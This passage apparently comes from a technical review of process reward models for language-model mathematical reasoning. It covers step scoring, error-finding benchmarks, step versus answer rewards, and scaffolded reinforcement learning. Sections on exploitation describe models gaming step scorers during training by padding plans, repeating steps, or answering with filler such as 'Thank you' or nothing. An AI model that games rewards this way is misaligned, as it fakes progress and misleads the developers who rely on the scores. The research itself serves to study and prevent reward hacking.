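Here π_φ is the scoring model, π_ref is a fixed reference model and β sets the scale. A token scores well if the scoring model assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does. The token scores add up to a score for the whole solution, and training raises that total for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. The method takes few resources because developers can keep updating the scoring model with the answers from new rollouts. But whenever cancelling gives the right answer, training raises the total score of the solution that used it.

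*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) similarly subtracts a reward model's score before a step from its score after the step, and counts the step as correct if the change exceeds a threshold. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) also learns step scores from outcome labels, but it assumes that a partial solution containing an error stays wrong however it continues. It therefore tries to find the first error, but the outcome label for the trace that cancels the sixes doesn't show that it contains one.

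### Critiques and checking programs

Some scorers write an analysis before giving a verdict. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe one in *GPRM* that reads the problem, the step, all the later steps, and the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them. It checks whether the step agrees with the earlier ones, whether later steps use it sensibly, and whether it serves the original problem and is correct in itself. They first trained it to imitate a stronger model's analyses of solutions with planted errors, then used reinforcement learning on difficult cases from PRM800K.

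Later steps help the scorer because an odd-looking detour may turn out to be necessary. In the paper's own test, a scorer that couldn't see later steps picked the wrong step as the first error in 37.6% of cases, compared with 15.7% when it could see them. But during a search, the scorer can't judge a new step until a model has written the rest of the solution. Later steps could also mislead the scorer. The trace for 16/64 uses the cancelled result and reaches the right answer, so only the check on the step itself is likely to catch the error.

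A critic can miss mistakes that its underlying model doesn't detect. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a language model's existing ability to judge solutions to train a scorer without labels, so that scorer presumably has the same limit.

Programs can label reasoning steps where the rules are explicit. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) generates step labels from planning problems. In a typical planning problem, every action has stated preconditions, so a program can check whether a step is legal regardless of whether the plan succeeds.

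A program that scores written mathematics must check the rule behind each step to catch invalid steps that happen to give the right value. If it only compares the values before and after each step, it will accept cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, because the two fractions are equal. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts only proofs that follow its formal rules. But a person or model must first translate the reasoning trace into Lean's language, and might replace a bad justification with a good one in the process.

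*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives a language model one block of a proof at a time to check. This method caught all the known errors in a competition proof about as often as the baseline did, and all those in a research paper more often.

### Combining the scores

Choosing between solutions usually requires one score for each. Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. Multiplying the step scores gives the solution a score of 0.342, while taking the minimum gives it 0.4.

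The two rules can rank solutions very differently. Twenty steps scored at 0.95 each have a minimum of 0.95 but a product of 0.358, almost as low as that of the three-step solution with one doubtful step. The low product is right if the scores are accurate and the errors independent, because small risks of error accumulate over twenty steps. If the scorer gives every step slightly less than 1 even when the step is sound, the product penalizes long solutions unfairly. Training on the product would then favour solutions with fewer and larger steps, which are harder to check.

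When developers reward each step separately, they must also decide how much credit a step gets for later rewards. Standard reinforcement learning adds the rewards up. *Stop Summation* (Jie Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the minimum instead. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each step only its own score. The table shows the return for each step if the model adds a harmless filler line, scoring 0.9, to the end of the three-step solution.

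| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Sum of own and later scores | 3.15 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Minimum of own and later scores | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Under the sum, the filler raises the return of the bad third step from 0.4 to 1.3, so the model can gain reward by writing more lines. The minimum removes that gain, but it gives the two good steps the same return as the bad one, so the algorithm needs other rollouts to tell them apart. Using only each step's own score gives the low return to the bad step alone, but it gives a step no credit for making later steps possible, so a model could learn to write correct lines that don't help solve the problem.

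### How well scorers find errors

ProcessBench, which Chujie Zheng and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there isn't one. Its problems range from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, and people marked the errors. If *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer picks the right step and *b* is the share of correct solutions it accepts, the result is

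F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A scorer that accepts every solution gets an F1 of 0. On the hardest of the four problem sets, the Math-Shepherd scorer accepted 73% of correct solutions but located only 14% of the errors, for an F1 of 23.8. The table gives averages over all four sets. The figure for the 72-billion-parameter model comes from Pandit and colleagues, and the others come from Zhang and colleagues.

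| Scorer | Type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Monte Carlo labels | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | PRM800K labels | 56.5 |
| GenPRM, 7B | Writes a critique first | 74.3 |
| GPRM, 14B | Writes a critique first | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Monte Carlo labels, filtered by a judge model | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | General reasoning model, prompted to judge | 87.9 |

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the Qwen team at Alibaba found that scorers trained on Monte Carlo labels generally did worse than those trained on human labels or on a language model's judgments. To address this, the team kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo estimate and a judge model agreed on where the error was.

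The team also criticized the usual test of a scorer, best-of-N, in which the scorer picks one of N solutions and only the final answer of that solution counts. A scorer isn't penalized for tolerating bad steps if the answer is right. Gan and colleagues reported that a scorer trained only on answer labels reached 73.9% on best-of-N, averaged over several values of N, while one trained on human step labels reached 69.1%. The order reversed on ProcessBench, where the answer-label scorer got 37.6 and the step-label scorer got 56.6. A high best-of-N score is therefore poor evidence that a scorer can recognize valid steps.

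Specialized scorers have improved a lot since Math-Shepherd, but GPRM is only 1.5 points ahead of a scorer half its size, and its 4B version ties with that scorer. o1-mini, a general model from 2024, leads, which suggests that being able to work through the mathematics matters more than special training as a scorer.

ProcessBench has also become too easy to show how well scorers would do on frontier work. For *Hard2Verify*, experts spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. They labelled strictly, also counting a step as wrong if it built on an earlier mistake. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen scorer got 37.3 for finding the first error, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. GPT-5 did best with 69.7. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker scorers marked nearly every step as correct, which *The Hidden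 Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls an under-critical mistake.

A scorer can also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests this on proofs written by models. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its explanation and location of the error matched the experts' in only 55.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 94% of the valid proofs but rejected only 49% of the invalid ones, and only 39.1% for reasons the experts shared. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best combined score under this stricter marking, at 65.1. Training on such verdicts would sometimes penalize the wrong steps.

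All these tests use mathematics, where it is relatively clear what follows from what. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also collects expert-annotated errors in medicine, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. On some of these tasks, experts found flaws better than the best models tested.

### Errors that the model repairs

Most scoring methods stop at the first error. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and correct it, though, and a scorer that writes off everything after the mistake would penalize the correction too. Gan and colleagues therefore score whether the reasoning contains an unresolved error at each point. For step *t*, their model estimates αₜ, the probability that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and βₜ, the probability that it repairs reasoning that was already wrong. The probability that the reasoning is valid after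 the step is then

pₜ = pₜ₋₁ · (1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁) · βₜ

starting from p₀ = 1. Suppose a model copies out 16/64, cancels the sixes, and then writes that this isn't allowed and divides both numbers by 16 instead. With invented probabilities:

| Step | α | β | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the fraction | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Cancels the sixes | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Corrects the mistake | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.81 |

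If repair were impossible, every β would be 0, p would be the product of the (1 − α) terms, and the final score would be 0.09. The familiar product rule is thus the special case in which no mistake can be repaired. Gan and colleagues score whether the argument the model ends up relying on is sound. Under the strict definition of a valid trace, the repaired trace would still fail because one of its steps is wrong.

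Gan and colleagues trained on a fifth of PRM800K together with a larger set of solutions that had only answer labels. Since the last p depends on every earlier α and β, training on an answer label can adjust the estimates for earlier steps. But using answer labels reintroduces the problem that right answers can come from invalid steps. They used a set that a judge model had filtered, which reduces such cases but can't rule them out.

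The combined training scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.6 for an ordinary scorer with the same human labels. Removing the repair term lowered the score only to 64.5, perhaps because ProcessBench tests only for finding the first error and gives no credit for recognizing recoveries. Removing it had a larger effect in a search that keeps and extends the most promising partial solutions, where accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.9%.

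It is less clear that the model has learned to track errors. PRM800K has almost no labels after a first mistake, so Gan and colleagues compared the repair estimates with another language model's verdicts. The estimates were generally higher where those verdicts indicated a recovery. But they also report 1 − α − β, which measures how much the state before a step affects the state after it, and its median was only 0.09. For a routine good step with α = 0.05, this would put β at about 0.86, as if almost any good step repaired earlier errors. This may be partly because training hardly constrains β when there is no earlier error to repair. Still, the figure suggests that the score at each point is largely independent of what came before.

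### Where an error starts

Sometimes an error becomes visible only after the step that caused it. Suppose a model solves x² = 3x by dividing both sides by x to get x = 3, and then writes that 3 is the only solution. A checker might accept the division, which looks routine, and object only to the last line, since x = 0 also works. Penalizing only that line would miss the division, which caused the error.

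Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, try to trace such errors to their source without training a new scorer. A language model checks whether each block of the solution follows from the earlier ones and whether it properly supports the next. If a block passes the first check but fails the second, the method splits that part of the solution into smaller steps and repeats the checks. It then lists up to five possible sources of the error, rewrites each in turn to see whether the inconsistency disappears, and picks the most plausible.

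The paper proves that the added check cannot delay the first alarm. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since a second test can only add alarms. The proof doesn't guarantee that the alarm is correct or that the method finds the true source.

With four language models on school mathematics from ProcessBench, the method located 0 to 5.8 percentage points more of the errors than a method that only checks forwards. On medical reasoning with planted errors, it located 8 to 15 points more, but it also wrongly rejected more of the correct solutions and still located fewer than half of the errors. A test with sums of increasing depth supports the explanation that errors spread. The two methods did about equally well at depth 2, but at depth 8 the new method scored 56.5 and the forward-only method 46.6.

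### Scoring a solution without its question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much scorers rely on the problem when they judge a solution. They measured how the scores changed when they removed the question, replaced it with a different problem's question, changed its numbers, or removed parts of the solution. Removing the question generally changed the scores least.

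They then used the altered inputs for best-of-N selection. A Qwen model averaged 64.4% on four sets of problems without a scorer. Picking the best of 16 solutions with a small process reward model raised this to 66.5%, or 66.1% if the scorer didn't get the question. The whole benefit of the scorer was only about two points, however, so this comparison can't show much. A weaker Llama model gives a clearer picture because it gained more from selection:

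| Input to the scorer, best of 8 | Outcome scorer | Process scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Question and solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Solution with the wrong question | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| No scorer | 24.8% | 24.8% |

Without the question, both scorers kept most of their benefit. With the wrong question, they did slightly worse than no scorer at all.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Xu and colleagues make. They conclude that the scorers judge a solution's internal consistency but not its "causality", meaning whether it follows from the question. However, a wrong question harms the scorers' performance, which shows that they do compare the solution with the question when they have one. Solutions also often restate the important numbers, so a scorer can check much of the arithmetic without the question. The experiment does show that a scorer can appear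 competent while missing a solution that consistently answers a slightly different problem. It provides little evidence about whether the scorer can recognize an invalid step, because an error such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is just as visible without the question.

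## Experiments comparing step rewards with answer rewards

The cleanest test of step rewards would train two copies of a model, one with step rewards and one with answer rewards, and compare their answers and traces. In most published experiments, something else also differs, such as the starting model or the amount of information in the reward.

### The first comparison, on school arithmetic

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with whole-number answers. They measured answer error, the share of test problems with a wrong final answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning trace contains at least one wrong step. Human raters checked 200 correctly answered problems per model.

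The process-supervised model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. The outcome-supervised model saw only five worked examples, then wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. At test time, both models gave the most common answer among 96 attempts. Answer error was almost the same, at 22.3% for the process-supervised model and 23.5% for the outcome-supervised model, but trace error was 11.4% for the first and 19.8% for the second.

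The raters often disagreed, so the size of that gap is uncertain. If a step counts as wrong only when both raters reject it, the trace error is 4.8% for imitation and 7.9% for the other method, a difference of about six traces in 200. If one rater's rejection is enough, the figures are 18.0% and 31.7%. Some of the errors are also in wording more than in logic. In one example, the model multiplied correctly throughout but wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

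This comparison doesn't test step rewards, because imitation trains the model on good steps without scoring the steps it writes itself. The runs with trained scorers come closer to testing step rewards, but in each of those runs a scorer also chose among the model's 96 attempts at test time.

| Starting point | Reinforcement used | Answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
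| Five examples | Scorer trained on answer labels | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on answer labels | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two models that started from human solutions did about equally well, so step labels had no visible benefit there. For the models that started from five examples, replacing the answer check with a scorer trained only on answer labels more than halved trace error. Uesato and colleagues found that this kind of scorer matched human step labels 85% of the time but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that the scorer could recognize a correct step more easily than it could work out the answer. They warn that this result may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps may lead to good outcomes more often.

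Better traces also didn't lead to more accurate answers on unfamiliar problems. On pre-algebra questions from another dataset, every model got 60% to 70% wrong, with no clear pattern by type of supervision.

### Choosing among finished solutions

About six months later, Lightman and colleagues reported a clear advantage for process supervision, but they asked a different question. They trained scorers but never used the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. They compared the scorers by best-of-N selection, which counts only the final answer of the chosen solution.

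With models built on GPT-4, the process scorer chose from 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems and picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of them. It also did best on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams newer than the model's training data, reaching 72.9% with 100 solutions per question, compared with 63.8% for the outcome scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote.

Lightman and colleagues trained the large outcome scorer on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem and the large process scorer on PRM800K, a set about a tenth as large that consists mostly of convincing solutions with wrong answers. To remove this difference, they ran a smaller experiment in which every scorer was trained on identical solutions and only the labels differed. The large process scorer stood in for human labellers. Process labels beat outcome labels at every training set size, from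 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

The size of process labels' advantage depends on how outcome labels are defined, and two definitions are reasonable. If a program checks only the final answer, a solution that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes counts as correct. That solution should count as wrong if the large scorer instead assigns the labels and marks a solution correct only when it accepts every step. The small scorers learned more from these stricter labels than from answer checking, but still less than from process labels.

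Lightman and colleagues preferred the stricter baseline because they thought wrong reasoning leads to right answers unusually often in competition mathematics, but they invited readers to judge for themselves. Comparing process labels with the stricter labels isolates the value of knowing where the first error is, because the stricter labels already include a judgment of the steps. The larger gap is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to pay for step labels, who would normally have only the answer check as an alternative.

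They attribute the apparent conflict with the 2022 results to scale. In their data, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and a larger number of step labels did better. This explanation is plausible because Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. But the newer experiment graded the chosen solutions only by their answers, so it shows that step labels help find correct answers, but not whether the reasoning in the chosen solutions was any better.

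### Why good selection may not mean good training

When a scorer selects among finished solutions, the model that writes them stays the same. The solutions remain the kind of text the scorer was trained on, and a scoring mistake affects only one problem. In reinforcement learning, the scores train the model. If the scorer rates some kind of text too highly, the model writes more of it, and the next round of training reinforces it again.

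Suppose one solution in 10,000 is an empty page that the scorer rates highly. With 16 solutions to choose from, an empty page turns up for about one problem in 600, so selection is barely affected. But if each training update multiplies the odds of an empty page by 1.5, empty pages make up over 70% of the model's output after 25 updates. Selection from thousands of solutions carries some of the same risk, because rare text that the scorer overrates has many chances to appear. On the easiest fifth of their problems, Lightman and colleagues found that the outcome scorer did slightly worse as the number of solutions grew.

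Training also has to divide the credit among the steps, whereas selection needs only one number per solution. How that number was calculated barely mattered in their experiment, where multiplying the step scores gave 78.2% and using the lowest step score gave 77.6%.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used one scorer, trained on PRM800K, both to select solutions and to train a model. When the scorer picked from 1,024 solutions to each problem in the MATH dataset, accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. But when they trained a model on the sum of the scorer's step scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

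### Step rewards checked against a chess engine

Learned scorers make mistakes that a model can exploit. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, avoided this problem by having programs check specific claims. Their models looked for the best move in chess puzzles. Each model first imitated 10,000 synthetic traces that compare up to three candidate moves in a fixed format. For each candidate, the trace states whether the move captures a piece or gives check, how the game would probably continue and how likely the player is to win.

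Reinforcement learning then continued from that same starting point with one of two rewards. The outcome version rewarded the chosen move, using a chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after it. The process version added

λ · Σₖ wₖ rₖ

where rₖ, between 0 and 1, measures how well claims of type *k* match the rules or the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. λ was 1. The weights wₖ add up to 1 and shift during training towards the types of claim the model still gets wrong. The weight for recognizing checks, for example, fell from one seventh to its floor of 0.05 within 20 steps. The puzzles and the training settings were otherwise the same.

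The table gives results on held-out positions. Win-rate error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's stated chances of winning and Stockfish's. Consistency is the share of positions where the model chose the candidate it had given the best chance of winning.

| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 | 96.1% |
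| with outcome reward | 53.4% | 45.2 | 72.1% |
| with outcome and process rewards | 53.6% | 21.8 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 21.5% | 34.6 | 97.8% |
| with outcome reward | 54.1% | 73.2 | 31.2% |
| with outcome and process rewards | 54.5% | 28.6 | 98.5% |

Process rewards made almost no difference to the moves, but the traces were far better on these measures. Outcome rewards made the traces worse than they had been after imitation.

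Part of that decline may come from the model dropping the expected format. Kim and colleagues count a missing win rate as an error of 100 points. In a smaller Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, outcome training raised the average error to that maximum and reduced consistency to zero, but the model still found the best move 54.6% of the time. Most likely, it had largely stopped writing win rates. A trace without them is less informative, but it isn't necessarily invalid. Other traces did contain false statements, such as a claim of a nonexistent forced checkmate in ten moves.

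The process reward also directly targets much of what the table measures, so improvement there is unsurprising. A second experiment gives better evidence that the benefit extends to parts of the reasoning that were not directly rewarded. On GSM8K, with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Kim and colleagues rewarded correct arithmetic in the steps and agreement between the trace and the final answer. Answer accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 76.0% for outcome training from the same starting point. The share of correct calculations rose from 65.8% to 90.5%, and agreement with the answer rose from 62.1% to 88.9%. When they used only the agreement signal as process supervision, 86.3% of the calculations were still correct, although nothing rewarded the arithmetic directly.

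A step can be arithmetically correct and still be invalid. The checker only compares values, so it would accept cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, or a correct multiplication in a problem that requires addition.

### Better answers with worse traces

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, got nearly the opposite result with a model of similar size. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K and varied only the reward. The process reward was the share of the model's steps whose results matched the dataset's worked solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as that solution. They also tried weighted mixtures of process and outcome rewards.

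| Reward | Answer accuracy | Valid traces | Steps matching the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |

Process-only training produced the fewest valid traces, and their length differed from that of the worked solutions by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for outcome-only training. The model tended to write long traces that repeated steps or contradicted themselves. These results contradict the abstract's claims that process-only training produces more valid traces and brings their length closer to that of the worked solutions.

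The results for traces come from just 45 questions, so 22% means about ten valid traces. Each reward also had only one training run, and Palandye and colleagues call the differences in accuracy indicative. It seems especially odd that the process-only model did worst on the share of matching steps, which is close to what its reward measured. This may be because the 45 questions include a higher proportion of long problems than the full test set.

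The ten-point gain in accuracy, if it is real, may not come from better credit assignment. The outcome reward uses only the answer, while the process reward uses the numbers in a worked solution, the last of which is normally the answer. So the process-only model received more information about each problem, and probably received the outcome signal as well.

An even mixture of process and outcome rewards reached 57.4% accuracy. With 10% process and 90% outcome reward, accuracy was 49.3%, lower than with outcome rewards alone. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflict at that ratio, but with a single run, the drop could also be due to chance.

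### How models exploit step scorers

The collapse that Cheng and colleagues observed happened because summing step rewards gave the opening steps a large return even when the solution that followed was wrong. Their scorer gave high marks to these steps, in which the model restated the problem and planned its approach, and low marks to incorrect calculations. The model therefore learned to plan at length and never solve the problem.

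Related failures occurred in other experiments. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes models that repeat unnecessary steps to collect more reward. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), step rewards climbed quickly while the text became repetitive and accuracy fell. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before producing a result. Its process reward rose after update 30 while its outcome reward declined.

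A scorer that writes out its judgment doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a side experiment on chess, Kim and colleagues replaced their checking programs with GPT-4o-mini, which graded whole traces for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The model trained this way often wrote as if it were thinking out loud, and two other language models rated its traces well below those produced after training with the checking programs. GPT-4o-mini may have rewarded the style of careful thought more than correct claims about the board.

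### Remedies for exploitation

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a score close to that of the weakest step. They multiply each step score rᵢ by a weight

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then add up the rewards as usual. With T = 0.1, as in their experiments, steps scored 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 receive rewards of about 0.004, 0.006 and 0.396. The weakest step supplies nearly all the reward.

This kept training stable for much longer. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy reached 49.3% with step scores alone and 48.3% with outcome rewards alone. Training with step scores also needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. These figures come from the best saved version of each model. Choosing that version requires problems with known answers, even when the training reward doesn't use those answers.

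The model still began to exploit the scorer at about step 270, answering problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right, so it couldn't detect that no solution would follow a harmless opening. Cheng and colleagues saw exploitation in every run that relied on step scores alone.

Adding outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems prevented this in the main experiment and raised average accuracy to 53.3%. Most of that gain comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the mixture of rewards scored 82.5% and each reward alone scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, all three versions averaged between 45% and 46%. The mixture also led by 2 to 4 points on two other models, so it probably helps, but by less than the gain in the main experiment.

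Checking solutions against known answers didn't fully protect training either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards, training collapsed at step 365. The model had begun to produce long, repetitive solutions, which still earned the answer reward because they ended in the right answer. Giving such solutions no reward barely helped, because the model produced other forms of repetition that the filter didn't catch.

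*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* proposes two other remedies that limit what a model can gain from extra steps. "Clip" gives most steps a reward of 0 and penalizes only those with low scores, so adding another high-scoring step earns nothing. "Delta" rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. When training sums these differences, the scores of later steps cancel, so each step's return depends on its own score and the final answer.

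*Cliff* (2026) assigns credit to a failed solution for the steps before its first mistake, which gives the model an incentive to pad that part with unnecessary steps. The paper derives a limit on the credit below which padding has no benefit. This limit was so low that the main experiments set the credit to zero.

Developers can also give the final answer priority over the step scores. In a worked example in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a correct answer earns the full base reward of 1 regardless of the step scores, and a model that repeats steps without reaching the correct answer loses 0.3. This reduces the incentive to repeat steps for partial credit, but a trace that cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 would again earn the full base reward.

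Another approach uses process rewards early in training and then removes them. In the video-editing experiment, lowering their weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the exploitation. The final score was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone, so the early process rewards brought little measurable gain.

These remedies mostly aim to keep answer accuracy from falling. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, report accuracy and signs of collapse such as repetition, but they don't report an independent check of the steps in correct solutions. Stable training is therefore weak evidence that the remaining reasoning traces are valid.

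### Whether the better traces are faithful

Such comparisons can show that one reward produces better traces than another on the tasks tested, provided the measure of quality is independent of the reward. Because graders and checking programs evaluate only the text, the comparisons can't show that the traces are faithful. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that a written trace need not represent the model's internal reasoning.

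Kim and colleagues also edited the win rates stated in the traces so that a different candidate had the highest one, and recorded how often the model's final move changed. It changed in 93.6% of positions after training with process rewards and in 41.5% after training with outcome rewards alone. The process-trained model clearly used the written win rates when it gave its answer.

But part of its reward was for choosing the move with the highest stated win rate, so the training targeted this link directly. The edit also tests only the last step. A model could choose a move before writing anything and then state win rates that favour it. Editing those win rates would still change the answer, even though the original ones played no part in the choice.

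## Experiments with help that is withdrawn during training

Trainers can also keep the reward for correct answers but make it easier to earn, by letting the model continue a half-finished solution, showing it a hint or starting it on easier problems. They later withdraw this help. Nearly all these experiments measure whether the model's final answers are right once it works alone, so they can show that it solves more problems, but not that its reasoning traces are valid.

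### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from 2024. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and GRPO compares each one with the rest of the group. Solution *i*, with reward Rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Every token of the solution shares this advantage, which takes the place of the return in the training update.

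Suppose the model makes eight attempts and all of them fail. Every reward and the mean are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a hint lets three attempts succeed, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each success then gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. But if the hint reveals so much that all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is 0 again.

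Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, work out how often a group contains both successes and failures. If each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance is

u(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

The chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is about 8% when the model's success rate is 1%, 99% when it is 50%, and 8% again when it is 99%. So the most useful hint brings the success rate to roughly 50%, and the model needs less help as it improves.

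The update makes a successful solution more likely when the model is given the problem with the hint. The test omits the hint, however, and the formula does not ensure that the improvement carries over to the problem alone. The methods below differ mainly in how they try to make it carry over.

### Moving the starting point back

In R3, a method from Xi and colleagues, the model is given less and less of a correct solution as training proceeds. They mark five or six starting points in each solution, at line breaks if it has them, and at each stage the model starts one point earlier. R3 uses an older algorithm than GRPO but addresses the same problem of too few successes.

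Xi and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on eight tasks in mathematics, logic, inference and reading. Average accuracy was 61.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 62.8% with staged training. Accuracy dropped when a new stage began, and they suspect that the model had overfitted to simple patterns in the early stages. They therefore mixed all the starting points throughout training, which raised the average to 65.6%. The best version of R3 thus doesn't withdraw help over time, because the model is sometimes given most of a solution and sometimes none of it throughout training.

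The harder starts seem to contribute most of the benefit. Xi and colleagues found that removing the starts nearest the answer made little difference to accuracy, while removing the farthest ones reduced it more.

R3's gain also depends on its settings. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, R3 scored 50.5% and ordinary reinforcement learning scored 44.7%. Xi and colleagues then varied R3's penalty for drifting from the starting model and its partial credit for wrong answers that are numbers. Every variant scored between 44.1% and 46.6%, losing most of the six-point advantage, so the advantage may partly reflect careful tuning.

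*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the help for each problem instead of using the same fixed set of starting points for all of them. For each problem, its method, AdaBack, keeps an interval, initially from 0 to 1, and reveals a share of the solution drawn at random from that interval. If the average reward falls below a threshold, that share becomes the lower limit of the interval. Otherwise, the share becomes the upper limit and the lower limit returns to 0.

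For example, suppose a solution has 200 tokens and the threshold is 0.5. AdaBack draws 0.6 and reveals the first 120 tokens. Only one of eight attempts succeeds, so the next draw comes from between 0.6 and 1. AdaBack draws 0.8 and reveals 160 tokens, and six of eight attempts succeed, so the next draw comes from between 0 and 0.8. AdaBack never again reveals more of a solution than the smallest share that has already brought success, so if an early group of attempts succeeds by luck, the model could get too little help with that problem later. AdaBack also occasionally reveals none of the solution, so that the model practises under test conditions.

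Amani and colleagues built a puzzle to show where such a schedule is indispensable. The model reads 16 bits and writes two more for each of them. The first is a free choice, and the second must equal

Zᵢ = Zᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Yᵢ ⊕ Xᵢ

where Xᵢ is the input bit, Yᵢ the free bit, and ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One mistake spoils the whole answer, so a random answer in the right format is correct once in 65,536 tries. With only the last pair of bits left to write, though, a guess is right half the time.

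A small Llama model first imitated 1,024 worked examples, which taught it the format but not the rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning then never earned more than the small reward for correct formatting. With AdaBack, the model learned the task in fewer than 700 updates, while R3's mixture had reached a reward of 0.8 out of 1 after more than 16,000 updates. This fits the proof that training in stages needs fewer samples when success is almost impossible to find by chance.

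The results on real mathematics are less dramatic. Every model in the table was first trained to imitate the worked solutions, so both methods had access to them. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | 1B model, ordinary | 1B model, AdaBack | 3B model, ordinary | 3B model, AdaBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.7 | 43.2 | 72.7 | 70.7 |
| GSM8K in base 7 | 14.4 | 24.5 | 45.4 | 49.9 |
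| Two GSM8K problems joined | 6.9 | 11.3 | 42.7 | 42.2 |
| MATH | 7.4 | 9.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 7.1 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 12.5 |

The smaller model improved on every test, most of all on base-7 arithmetic, which it had probably rarely seen before. The larger model improved less overall and did slightly worse on two tests. Amani and colleagues also found no benefit for Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K or for an instruction-tuned Llama on MATH, because these models soon solved nearly all the training problems anyway.

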